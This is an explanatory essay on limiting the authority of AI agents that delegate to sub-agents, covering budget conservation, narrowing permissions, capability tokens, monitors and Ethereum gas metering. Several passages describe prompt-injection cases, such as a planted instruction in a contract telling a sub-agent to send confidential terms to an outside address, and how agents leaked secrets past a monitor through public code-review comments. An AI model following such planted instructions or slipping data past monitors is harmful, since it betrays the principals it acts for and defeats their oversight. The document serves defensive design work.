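# Autonomous decision authority as a finite budget in chains of AI agents

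## What it means to budget an agent's authority

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to do things such as send email, edit files, call paid services or place orders. Its authority is whatever it is allowed to bring about without further approval. Budgeting that authority means setting a numerical limit, such as a sum of money or a number of deletions, after which the agent must stop or ask. Companies have long budgeted their staff's authority with spending limits and approval thresholds. Budgeting is harder for AI agents because they now hand work to other agents, and a limit that binds one agent may not bind the group it creates.

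### How authority travels

The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and gets its authority from. An agent given a large task may act as an orchestrator, which divides the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents, and these may divide their parts again. The sequence from principal to orchestrator to sub-agents is the delegation chain, which can branch and rejoin.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some means for the parties to establish trust. Delegating a job therefore means giving the recipient a right to act and making it answerable for the result, as well as dividing up the work. Recipients vary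 widely in their discretion, meaning the choices that the principal's instructions do not settle. A sub-agent that carries out a narrow specification has much less discretion than one that may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own.

An orchestrator can delegate to a sub-agent by calling a tool with a written prompt, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building agents on its Claude models. The sub-agent ordinarily receives none of the parent's conversation, so the prompt has to contain any file paths or earlier decisions it needs. A developer can list the tools that a sub-agent gets; if the developer lists none, the sub-agent inherits every tool that the software makes available to sub-agents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the built-in sub-agents also inherit the parent conversation's permission rules. By default, then,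 delegation copies authority without reducing the parent's, and a tenth sub-agent receives as much as the first.

By default, the same software limits sub-agents to three layers of nesting and twenty running at once, but it doesn't limit spending unless the developer sets a cap. These settings restrict the number of agents and the cost of running them, but they don't count actions that affect the outside world, such as placing orders or deleting records.

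### Capability, permission, autonomy and budget

Suppose an agent buys office equipment. Its capability is what it is able to do, such as compare quotes and fill in any supplier's order form. Its permission is what it is allowed to do, which might include ordering from approved suppliers but never signing a lease. Its autonomy is what it does without asking. Authority, as defined above, combines permission with autonomy, since it covers the permitted actions that need no further approval. A budget limits the amount of authority, and so how much the agent may do.

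Capability and permission also differ in human organisations, where a competent employee may still need approval to act. Software lacks the professional norms that restrain the employee. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that without explicit access controls, automated systems act up to the limits of what they can do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, develop a procedure for ExxonMobil based on this distinction. They rate an agent's technical capability on one five-level scale and its allowed autonomy on another, and the capability rating sets only the maximum for the allowed level. They apply this to a data-engineering agent already in use, which rates high on capability but is deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy by the company.

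Autonomy also varies independently of permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has few permissions and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps pausing for feedback has low autonomy. The "user" may itself be an AI agent, so a sub-agent that checks every step with its orchestrator has low autonomy in their sense, even if no person sees any of the steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and this further blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability.

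These schemes tend not to address how many actions an agent may take. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, traces damaging actions by language-model applications to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, but does not list an excessive number of actions as a cause. At the fourth level of the ExxonMobil scale, an agent may take irreversible actions towards a goal that people have set, within constraints fixed beforehand, but the level's definition does not limit how many. An agent with suitable tools, narrow permissions and sensible supervision can still take a permitted action too many times.

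### What a working budget needs

A working budget needs a unit, an amount deducted for each action, a rule for splitting the budget among agents, a trusted ledger, and a rule for what happens when the budget runs out.

An authority budget could be measured in many units. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) budgets tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), calls to outside services, search queries, computing time and money. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) also budgets disclosures to particular recipients and the number of outside effects. It keeps each as a separate entry, so an agent cannot by default trade unspent money for extra disclosures. None of these is obviously a unit of authority, and much of the dispute over budgets is about what could count as one decision.

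The charge is the amount that an action takes from the budget. An order might be charged at one unit, at its price, or at the loss the principal would be left with if the purchase turned out badly. The timing of the charge also matters. Ye and Tan point out that nobody knows how many tokens a model call will use until the call returns, so one large call can overshoot the limit before any monitor reacts. That may be tolerable for a computing bill, but a charge made after the action comes too late to prevent an irreversible effect, which is a change in the outside world that cannot be fully undone. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) therefore has the system make a reservation, which sets an amount aside before the action and settles it afterwards. A trusted pricing service sets the charge, never the agent, because a compromised agent could describe a non-refundable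 payment as refundable.

Ye and Tan propose splitting the budget equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, or by having agents request shares that a coordinator grants. They suggest holding back about 10 to 15 per cent for unexpected needs.

The ledger records what the principal has issued and what the agents have reserved and spent, and it must be stored where the agents cannot rewrite it. In Zhu and Wang's design, the models can propose work but cannot create credit, settle a charge or grant a refund. Stating an agent's limit in its prompt may help it plan, but does not enforce the limit. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that a model can ignore such an instruction and that an attacker can override it, for instance with text planted in a document the agent reads.

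The simplest rule is to halt when the budget reaches zero. Anthropic's software does roughly this. When a query reaches a spending cap, the software starts no more sub-agents, stops those still running in the background, and ends the query with an error. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design can also pass the request to someone with the power to approve it. Approval creates a separate, recorded allowance and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged, so an auditor can later tell an approved excess from a ledger failure. The choice also affects the work, since an agent that halts after buying two of three matching parts has used most of its budget and left its principal with two useless parts.

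### Attenuation and conservation

Attenuation means passing on a permission no broader than the one received. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without experiments, expresses this as comparisons between a parent's delegation and a child's. The child's permissions and scope must be subsets of the parent's, its budget must not exceed what the parent has left, and its authority must expire no later than the parent's.

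Each of those comparisons involves a single child. Two children can both pass and still hold more between them than their parent ever had. Sharma and Shah close the gap with a further condition for a parent with several children at work at once:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ R

Here b₁ to bₙ are the budgets of the n children, and R is the parent's remaining budget when it delegates. This is the conservation rule: delegation creates no new budget. The parent may also spend on its own account. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) puts that cost on the left-hand side and the parent's whole budget on the right, with retries drawing on the same pool, so that a failed attempt does not earn a fresh allowance. Seen as bookkeeping, conservation is an equation that has to hold at every moment:

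kept by the parent + held by the children + spent = issued

Reserved amounts count as held until the ledger settles them. Zhu and Wang's version has six entries instead of three because it tracks credit in transit and actions whose outcome is still unknown.

The two rules are related, but neither can replace the other. If no budget is negative and the children's budgets together stay within R, each one must also stay within R, so conservation implies the budget part of attenuation. The reverse does not follow, because budgets that each stay within R can together exceed it. Conservation also does not limit the kinds of action an agent can take, so a conserved budget of three orders does not stop a sub-agent from ordering from a banned supplier.

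A budget needs a running balance, which a limit that only shrinks may not provide. Zhu and Wang give the example of AIP, a protocol that carries agents' identities and permissions between systems. Its credentials include a dollar ceiling that can only fall along the chain, but the ceiling applies to each credential separately. A parent with a $100 ceiling could issue two credentials for $100 each, and unless another part of the system adds up the spending, the agents holding them could spend $200 in total without exceeding either ceiling. Sharma and Shah also require the accounting to be atomic, meaning that the check and the deduction happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous delegations could each be approved for three units when only three remain.

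### Three orders and two sub-agents

Suppose a company allows a purchasing orchestrator to place three non-cancellable orders. The orchestrator leaves the buying to two sub-agents, one for laptops and one for desks.

If two sub-agents each receive a copy of the permission to place up to three orders, together they can place six. This satisfies attenuation, since neither sub-agent may do anything that the orchestrator could not. Narrower copies can still exceed the original limit of three. Two sub-agents limited to two orders each can place four, and five sub-agents limited to one each can place five. With three orders each, the twenty sub-agents that Anthropic's software runs at once by default could place sixty.

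If the orchestrator instead splits its budget, giving one sub-agent two orders and the other one, the sub-agents can place at most three orders in total however they behave, as long as every order must pass through the ledger.

| Event | Orchestrator holds | Laptop agent holds | Desk agent holds | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues the budget | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The orchestrator splits it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
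| The desk agent places an order | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The desk agent tries to order again and the ledger refuses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The laptop agent places an order | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The laptop agent finishes and returns the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The orchestrator passes the last unit to the desk agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fourth row shows the drawback of splitting the budget. The desk agent could have used another order, and the company had placed only one of the three it had authorised, but the other sub-agent held the unused units. Ye and Tan reduce this waste by returning unused budget to a shared pool, as in the last two rows. This is safe only if the laptop agent has no order still on its way to a supplier.

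Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give a larger example of the same problem. Fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A supplier's price alert then gives all fifty a reason to buy at once. If orders count at their full value, five orders of $50,000 would reach the company's limit, but a check that examines each order separately would allow all fifty because each is within the agent's own limit.

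Counting orders is also crude, since a box of pens and a delivery van each use up one unit. People generally accept the arithmetic of conservation but disagree about whether there is anything worth applying it to. Some would narrow permissions at every step and count nothing, in the tradition of object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each let a program use one particular thing. Ye and Tan would meter resources such as tokens, calls and money, much as the Ethereum blockchain charges "gas" for each step of a computation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would meter irreversible loss. A precedent for this is the privacy budget, which caps the total that many small disclosures can reveal about a person. The remaining view is that authority is not a quantity at all, because harm can depend on which actions an agent combines. In Muruaga's example, an agent that may read confidential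 documents and may send email leaks a document by doing both.

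## The case for permissions that only narrow

Advocates of attenuation alone would give each sub-agent the smallest permission its task requires and forbid it to pass on anything broader, but they would not count its actions. The approach comes from object capabilities, a computer security idea from the 1960s. It protects against harms that counting does not prevent. For example, a sub-agent with a budget of one email could still use that email to leak a confidential contract.

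### Object capabilities and the confused deputy

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its holder to use it. In most systems, a program requests a file by name, and the operating system separately checks whether the program may open it. In a capability system, a program that may not use a file has no way to refer to it. Each program starts with a few references and can get more only by creating new resources or by receiving references from programs that already hold them.

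Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988. He described a compiler that could write to any file in its own directory, which also held the computer's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler overwrote the bills, which the user had no right to change, because it applied its own permission to a name the user supplied. A capability system would have prevented this, because the user would have had to pass the compiler a reference to the output file and had no reference to the billing file.

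Language models are easily confused deputies because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator gives the formatting to a sub-agent, but the contract contains a planted instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address first. If the sub-agent has all the orchestrator's permissions, it may be able to send them, but if it can only reply to the user, it can't send them even if it tries to follow the instruction.

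A holder can also pass on a weaker version of a capability. Suppose the purchasing orchestrator holds a reference to an ordering service. It can create a small program that forwards laptop orders to the service and rejects everything else, and give the laptop agent a reference to that program only. The laptop agent can't go around the forwarder, because it has no reference to the service behind it. The laptop agent can put a narrower forwarder in front of the first and pass on a reference to that one. The orchestrator can also switch off its forwarder, which cuts off every agent further down the chain.

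### How a macaroon narrows

Within one computer, the operating system or programming language can protect references from forgery, but services on different machines need cryptography for this. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that works like a web cookie but carries restrictions, called caveats. The holder can add caveats without contacting the service that issued the credential.

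The design relies on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the key. Applied to the purchasing example, the steps are:

1. The ordering service picks a random identifier and a root key K that only the service knows. It computes s₀ = H(K, identifier).
2. The service adds the caveat "the supplier is on the approved list", using s₀ as the key for the next hash: s₁ = H(s₀, first caveat). It gives the orchestrator the identifier, the caveat and s₁, and keeps s₀ to itself.
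3. The orchestrator adds "the item is a laptop" and computes s₂ = H(s₁, second caveat). It gives the laptop agent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but withholds s₁.
4. When the laptop agent places an order, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks that the order satisfies both caveats.

The laptop agent can add a caveat, such as a maximum price, because the next hash needs only s₂ as its key. To remove the laptop caveat, it would need s₁, and finding s₁ would mean working back from a hash to its key. If the agent deletes the caveat from the text, the service's result will no longer match.

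Some caveats require fresh evidence from another service, such as confirmation that a user is logged in or that nobody has revoked the credential. The main weakness of macaroons is that only the target service can verify them, because verification starts from the root key. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older public-key credentials lack this limitation and that macaroons improve on them only in efficiency and ease of adoption.

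### Delegation tokens for agents

Two proposals from 2026 adapt this idea to agents, using public-key signatures so that any tool with the issuer's public key can check a token. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and neither is a standard. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, defines a token's capability set C as all the combinations of tool and arguments that it permits, and requires that

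C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

at every delegation. If a parent token allows a tool to open PDF, CSV and XLSX files, its holder can derive a token for PDF and CSV but not one for PDF and DOCX. The parent's holder must sign the child token, which may not outlive the parent or exceed the permitted depth of the chain. The child also contains a hash of its exact parent, so nobody can detach it from one task and attach it to another. To use a token, an agent signs each call with its private key, which makes a stolen copy useless by itself.

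*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) sets out similar rules, and Asor hopes to merge the two designs. Asor's tokens can also include numerical limits, such as a maximum of 5,000 database rows, which a child may lower but not raise.

Both authors emphasise that a tool can check the whole chain offline. In an existing standard for exchanging tokens, an agent normally contacts an authorisation server at every delegation, so the chain depends on that server being available. With an attenuating token, an orchestrator can delegate to twenty sub-agents without contacting a server. If each token stays within its parent, then a token five levels down also stays within the root, and checking this requires no information about other branches. The method needs no unit of authority, no value for each action, and no forecast of how many actions a task will take. It also avoids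 the waste in the purchasing example, where the desk agent had to stop because the laptop agent held the unused orders.

Niyikiza notes that an attacker can still confuse an agent that holds a narrow token by steering it among the resources the token covers. Niyikiza therefore advises issuers to make tokens as narrow as the task permits.

### What happens when an attacker controls the agent

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested how well attenuation confines a sub-agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They wrote a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. At each delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token for the sub-task, tied to the receiving agent's identity. It checks that token at every tool call. For comparison, they built a system in which the main agent passes one broad credential to every sub-agent and the models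 decide what is allowed.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran 2,000 randomised scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the shared credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also withstood eleven attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. An attacker who could both steal the token and impersonate the sub-agent got through, as Dantuluri and Sundi had expected.

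The gap between 8,100 and 1.5 is partly an artefact, because the comparison system is built to permit everything and a bigger test environment would have widened the gap. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells a product built on the same principles, put more weight on the finding that a confined sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with its environment. That emphasis seems right. But the 1.5 counts different actions, not how often each can be repeated. If one of them is placing an order, the figure is the same whether the sub-agent can order once or a thousand times.

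*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) provides some direct evidence that limiting the number of calls is a poor substitute for narrow permissions. The paper's system, AgentCap, issues tokens limited to one action, resource and declared purpose, and checks whether sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source. In a small scripted test, an agent with full permissions for the session carried out all three malicious calls. A system that limited only the lifetime of tokens and the number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. AgentCap blocked the three malicious calls and completed the intended work.

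Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. AgentCap cut the attackers' success rate from 33 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 46 to 5 per cent with the older GPT-4o, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, by 7 and 3 percentage points respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, and the checks on arguments probably account for some of the reduction in successful attacks. To test delegation itself, they scripted nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in another session, and AgentCap rejected all nine.

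### DelegateGuard and the limits of attenuation

DelegateGuard applies attenuation to the movement of data. Tran-Truong and colleagues write each grant of authority as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

where h is the holder, p the purpose, L the labels of the data it may carry, O the permitted operations, S the permitted destinations, d the number of further delegations allowed, and r a mark that shows whether anyone has revoked the grant. A child's purpose must fall within its parent's purpose, its three sets must be subsets of the parent's, and its d must be smaller. A monitor outside the language model checks every proposed action against the grant and blocks it if anyone has revoked a grant higher up the chain.

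In the contract example, the orchestrator may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send text to the user or to internal systems. The formatting agent may only transform and transmit, and only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's grant, the monitor rejects the delegation before the agent starts.

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to plant malicious instructions and three kinds of violation. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every attempt. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model. The result mainly confirms that the monitor follows its rules, since each attack required something outside the grant.

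A harder test used conversations over several turns, in which the Qwen model could revise its plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the monitor and in nine with it. The agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks with the monitor running. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the sub-agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read, and it put the secret in one of them.

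Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, and ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends. If an agent may legitimately use a destination that an outsider can observe, the monitor permits some harmless message to it. A message containing a secret looks identical to the monitor if the agent sends it under the same grant with the same declared labels, so the monitor must permit that too, and the outsider can read it.

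A monitor that reads the content does no better overall. In a set of 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the granted authority, DelegateGuard let three leaks through. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing messages let none through, but it also blocked four of five legitimate deliveries. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of control. A simple list of approved destinations leaked the same three secrets as DelegateGuard, so attenuation did not reduce leaks compared with the list. However, DelegateGuard blocked ten other actions that the list permitted, in which a sub-agent acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an approved destination.

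Attenuation also preserves any mistake in the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to the orchestrator's permissions, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before.

### Who gets the last order

The proof of Proposition 1 also applies to repetition. Suppose a monitor keeps no record of earlier actions. If it permits an order for one laptop, it will keep permitting the same order until the permission expires or someone revokes it, because nothing it checks has changed.

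In the purchasing example, an orchestrator with one order left could give each sub-agent a token for one order, and the company would end up with four orders instead of three. A tool that checks either token back to the root would find nothing wrong, because whether the last order is still available depends on what has happened in the other branch.

AgentCap's tokens include a limit on the number of calls, and its gateway counts calls against that limit. But the delegation rule compares each child's limit only with its parent's, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao set no limit on the children's total. Asor describes the offline check as free of side effects, so it cannot reduce a balance. Ten requests for 5,000 rows each would therefore all pass under a ceiling of 5,000 rows.

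Niyikiza's draft lists the number of times an agent uses a tool among the things that the tokens do not restrict, and recommends rate limits and monitoring. Asor's draft leaves any limit on the number of children to whoever issues the tokens. Neil (2026), replying to Niyikiza on an IETF mailing list, pointed out that the parent token remains valid after another token is derived from it. Neil was worried about agents replaying other agents' tokens. Short lifetimes and signed calls help with that, but they don't limit the number of uses, because an orchestrator that has delegated its last order can still place that order itself.

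Short token lifetimes alone don't replace counting calls. AgentCap's example policy for payments gives each token a lifetime of 30 seconds and a single call. Without the call limit, an agent that made one payment a second could make 30 before the token expired.

A better answer is to narrow each permission until it covers a single order, such as order 417, for twenty laptops from a particular supplier at a particular price. Both sub-agents could hold that permission and submit the order, and the company would still get one delivery if the supplier ignored repeated order numbers. This works well when someone knows the orders in advance, but it removes most of the discretion the company wanted to give the orchestrator by allowing it three orders of its choosing. The supplier must also keep a small ledger of the order numbers it has already filled.

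Niyikiza requires something similar for payments, deletions and other irreversible calls. The tool that receives a call must store the identifier of each signed request, so that nobody can submit the same request twice. An agent can still sign a new request for another laptop, but the rule weakens the argument from offline checking, because the actions for which a count matters most already require stored records. Macaroons could support a count in much the same way. All macaroons derived from one original share its identifier, so the ordering service could keep a single total for that identifier and stop at three.

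### Capabilities that can be used up

Defenders of capabilities also reply that a capability can represent something consumable. KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system from the 1980s, treated computing resources this way. A program could run only while it held a meter with processor time left, and it got its storage from a space bank. Meters and space banks formed hierarchies, and what a program consumed counted against the levels above it as well as its own. In such a hierarchy, two sub-agents could each have a limit of three orders but place only three in total if the meter above them also held three.

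Designers of capability systems aim for least authority, meaning that a program gets no more authority than its task needs. In *Scarce Objects*, Nick Szabo (2004) argues that ordinary capabilities violate this principle because they permit unlimited use, which no task needs. He proposes tickets that are each good for a fixed number of uses. An issuer signs the tickets, and a transfer agent keeps a list of cancelled ticket numbers. Whenever someone uses a ticket or passes it on, the transfer agent cancels the old number so the previous holder can't use it again. The paper sketches this design without an implementation, but the objection is a good one. If least authority is the reason to narrow an agent's permissions, it's hard to see why the number of actions should be exempt.

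*Capability-based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) describes the best-known design of this kind, a simple form of money built from object capabilities. An ordinary capability works poorly as money because a holder who gives it away still has it. The design therefore keeps the money in a purse, an object that contains a balance. Programs can share references to the purse as freely as any other reference, but all of them lead to the same balance.

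According to the documentation for Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint*, a working version of the design, a mint can create a purse with any starting balance. A purse can report its balance, create a new empty purse of the same currency, and take a deposit from another purse. To split a purse of three units, the orchestrator creates two empty purses from it, then deposits two units in one and one in the other. It gives the first purse to the laptop agent and the second to the desk agent.

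A deposit must subtract from one purse exactly what it adds to the other. In the original design, the receiving purse gets a subtraction function from the paying purse in a sealed container that only purses from the same mint can open. It opens the container and uses the function to subtract the amount, which fails if the paying purse has too little. It increases its own balance only after the subtraction succeeds. A counterfeit purse can't produce a container that opens, and no holder can raise a balance without lowering another.

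To place an order, a sub-agent offers its purse to the ordering service, which deposits one unit from it into the service's own purse before contacting the supplier. If the desk agent tries a second order, the deposit fails. The orchestrator could also give both sub-agents a reference to the same purse. They could then divide the three orders between them in any combination, so unused orders wouldn't be stuck with one agent, but the laptop agent might use all three before the desk agent started.

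Purses and narrow permissions work well together. The ordering service can require both a valid token and a unit from the purse, so the token controls what the sub-agent may buy and the purse controls how often.

Whoever controls the mint can create new units, so the company must keep it away from the orchestrator. The company must also trust the machine that runs the purses to complete both halves of each deposit, and make sure that agents can reach suppliers only through the ordering service. Together, the mint and the purses are a ledger. Capabilities can enforce a budget, but only by giving up the independence that made attenuation attractive, since an agent can no longer split or spend its authority without a trusted record of the balances.

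Programmers have usually presented such banks as programs on one machine that finish each transfer before starting the next, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* describes a version that uses only messages and doesn't wait for immediate replies. Agents spread over several machines would need a design like that, and a way to ensure that only one of them owns each unit at a time.

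## Gas limits: paying for each step of a computation

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and it already splits budgets among the programs that run on it. Each step a program runs uses up units called gas, and when one program calls another, it passes on some of its own gas. Ethereum has worked this way since 2015, so its history also shows how metering can go wrong.

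### Why Ethereum charges for computation

Ethereum's programs, called smart contracts, hold money and data and run when someone sends them a transaction. Every computer that checks the blockchain, called a node, runs the same code to confirm the result, so a contract that looped forever would stall the whole network.

Nodes can't screen out contracts that would run forever, because no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. This is known as the halting problem. People can answer the question for many particular programs, but Ethereum accepts code from anyone. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014) therefore requires the sender of each transaction to set a gas limit. The network stops the program when the gas runs out, so nobody has to predict whether it would stop on its own.

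Banning loops would not have been enough to limit computation. The whitepaper describes a chain of 51 loop-free contracts in which each contract calls the next one twice and the last performs a single step. One transaction to the first contract makes the last one run 2⁵⁰ times, which is more than a thousand trillion. Someone inspecting a single contract would see only two calls, and they couldn't always trace the chain beforehand because a contract can choose which contract to call while it is running. If each agent delegated to two more, their number would grow the same way, so limiting how many sub-agents each one can have would not keep the total small in a deep chain.

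### One transaction from start to finish

The sender of a transaction sets the gas limit and offers a price per unit of gas in ether, Ethereum's currency. Ethereum's rules fix how much gas each operation uses. In the whitepaper's example, someone sends 10 ether to a contract that stores a name if the requested entry is still empty. The gas limit is 2,000, the price is 0.001 ether per unit, and the gas charges are those planned in 2014:

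1. The network takes the largest possible fee from the sender, which is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 ether.
2. It charges 5 gas for each of the transaction's 170 bytes, or 850 gas, which leaves 1,150.
3. It moves the 10 ether from the sender to the contract.
4. The contract finds the entry empty and stores the name. This uses 187 gas and leaves 963.
5. The network refunds the unused gas, worth 0.963 ether, so the sender has paid a fee of 1.037 ether.

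The first step reserves the sender's money, and the last step settles what is owed. The sender therefore can't run up a bill they are unable to pay, and setting the limit higher than the program needs costs nothing extra.

If the sender had set a limit of 1,000 gas, only 150 would have remained after the charge for bytes, less than the 187 needed to store the name. The network would have stopped the program and reversed everything it had done. The sender would have got the 10 ether back but lost the whole fee of 1 ether, because the nodes had still done the work. An attacker who starts an endless loop likewise pays for every step until the gas runs out.

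Reversal also makes it safe for a computation to stop halfway. The whitepaper describes a contract that pays out a customer's balance and then sets the balance to zero. An attacker supplies enough gas for the payment but too little for the second step, hoping to withdraw the same balance again. The attack fails because the network reverses the payment when the gas runs out.

### Passing gas from one contract to another

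A contract that calls another can set how much gas to forward. The called contract spends from that amount and returns the rest. In another example from the whitepaper, a contract receives 1,000 gas, uses 600 and calls a second contract, which uses 300, leaving the first with 100. The call creates no new gas, so conservation holds.

If the second contract runs out of gas, the network reverses its changes and those of any contracts it called. The first contract can carry on, having lost at most the gas it forwarded. This protects, for example, a financial contract that takes the median of nine price feeds. An attacker who controls one feed could make it loop forever, but the financial contract can still finish if it forwarded only a little gas to each feed. An orchestrator that consults nine sub-agents could protect itself in the same way by giving each one a separate budget.

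Conservation is easy to maintain here because the caller waits while the called contract runs. Two contracts in the same transaction never spend gas at the same moment, so they can't both claim the last unit the way agents working in parallel can.

A contract could originally forward all its remaining gas, and calls could nest up to 1,024 deep. An attacker could start a contract close to that depth so that its own calls would fail. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, one of the numbered proposals by which developers change Ethereum's rules, introduced a softer limit. If a contract has N units left after paying for the call itself, the most it can forward is

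N − ⌊N/64⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The caller therefore keeps about one sixty-fourth. A contract that asks to forward more passes on this maximum.

Suppose the first contract has 1,000,000 units of gas and every contract forwards as much as it can. Ignoring the gas used by the calls themselves, 984,375 units remain available after one call. After n calls, the fraction remaining is about (63/64)ⁿ, which is 85 per cent after ten calls and 21 per cent after a hundred. With the gas used by the calls included, Buterin estimated that chains would in practice end at a depth of about 340, so the budget itself now limits the depth.

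The rule also leaves each caller some gas to respond with if the called contract uses everything it received, but this may not be enough. The first contract in this example keeps 15,625 units, while *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives the current charge for storing one new entry as 20,000. The rule would not help the purchasing orchestrator, because one sixty-fourth of three orders rounds down to zero. An orchestrator with a small budget has to decide what it may need to do after a failure and hold back enough for that.

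### The 2016 attacks and the price of a disk search

In 2016 attackers slowed Ethereum down without exceeding any gas limit by sending transactions that looked up large numbers of accounts. Each lookup could force a node to search its disk, which is slow, but used very little gas. For example, checking the size of another contract's code cost 20 gas, so a budget of 1,000,000 gas could pay for up to 50,000 checks.

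EIP-150 raised that price to 700, which cut the number of checks to about 1,400. It also raised the price of reading an account's balance from 20 to 400, of reading a stored entry from 50 to 200, and of calling another contract from 40 to 700. *ECIP 1015* (Burns, 2016) proposed the same changes for the separate Ethereum Classic chain as a way to mitigate the attacks then under way.

The increases were too small. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-2929* quotes researchers who replayed the chain's history and found that the malicious transactions took 20 to 80 seconds each, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. EIP-2929 raised the prices again, roughly tripling them, which was expected to cut the worst case to between 7 and 27 seconds.

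Prices also go out of date without any attack. Looking something up takes longer as the amount of stored data grows, and the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884* repriced storage reads after measurements showed that reads of storage and accounts took up the most processing time. The right price can also depend on the kind of system doing the work. Buterin (2024), in *EIP-7667*, notes that developers priced hash functions by how long an ordinary processor takes to run them. Some systems now also produce a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, and for them those prices are far too low. Silva (2026), in *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904*, describes how developers check prices against benchmarks that they run many times.

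Correcting the gas charge for an operation can break existing programs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports a replay of past transactions under the charges planned for Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam. Most transactions were unaffected, and others needed only a higher gas limit. A small group failed even with a much higher limit, typically because a programmer had written a fixed amount of gas into a call. A company that raised the charge for an agent's action could cause the same kind of failure in sub-agents that had already received their budgets.

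These episodes are good evidence that counting operations accurately offers little protection when the charges are wrong. The meter worked throughout the 2016 attacks, but the attackers chose the operations that were most underpriced for the computing resources they used. Ethereum's developers could find the error by timing the operations, but an agent's principal has no comparable way to measure the harm an email might do.

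### Transaction caps and separate kinds of gas

Since the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, a single transaction may use at most 2²⁴ gas, or about 16.8 million. Previously, one transaction could fill an entire block, the batch of transactions that the network adds every 12 seconds (Wahrstätter, *Fusaka Update*, 2025). That let attackers clog the network and would have made it hard to process transactions in parallel. The *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2025) found that the cap would have affected 96,564 of about 252 million transactions over six months, or 0.04 per cent.

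Wahrstätter advises people to split larger jobs into several transactions. The cap therefore limits each transaction but not what one sender does in total, much as a dollar ceiling on each credential doesn't limit total spending. A separate limit on each block restricts the total for all senders together.

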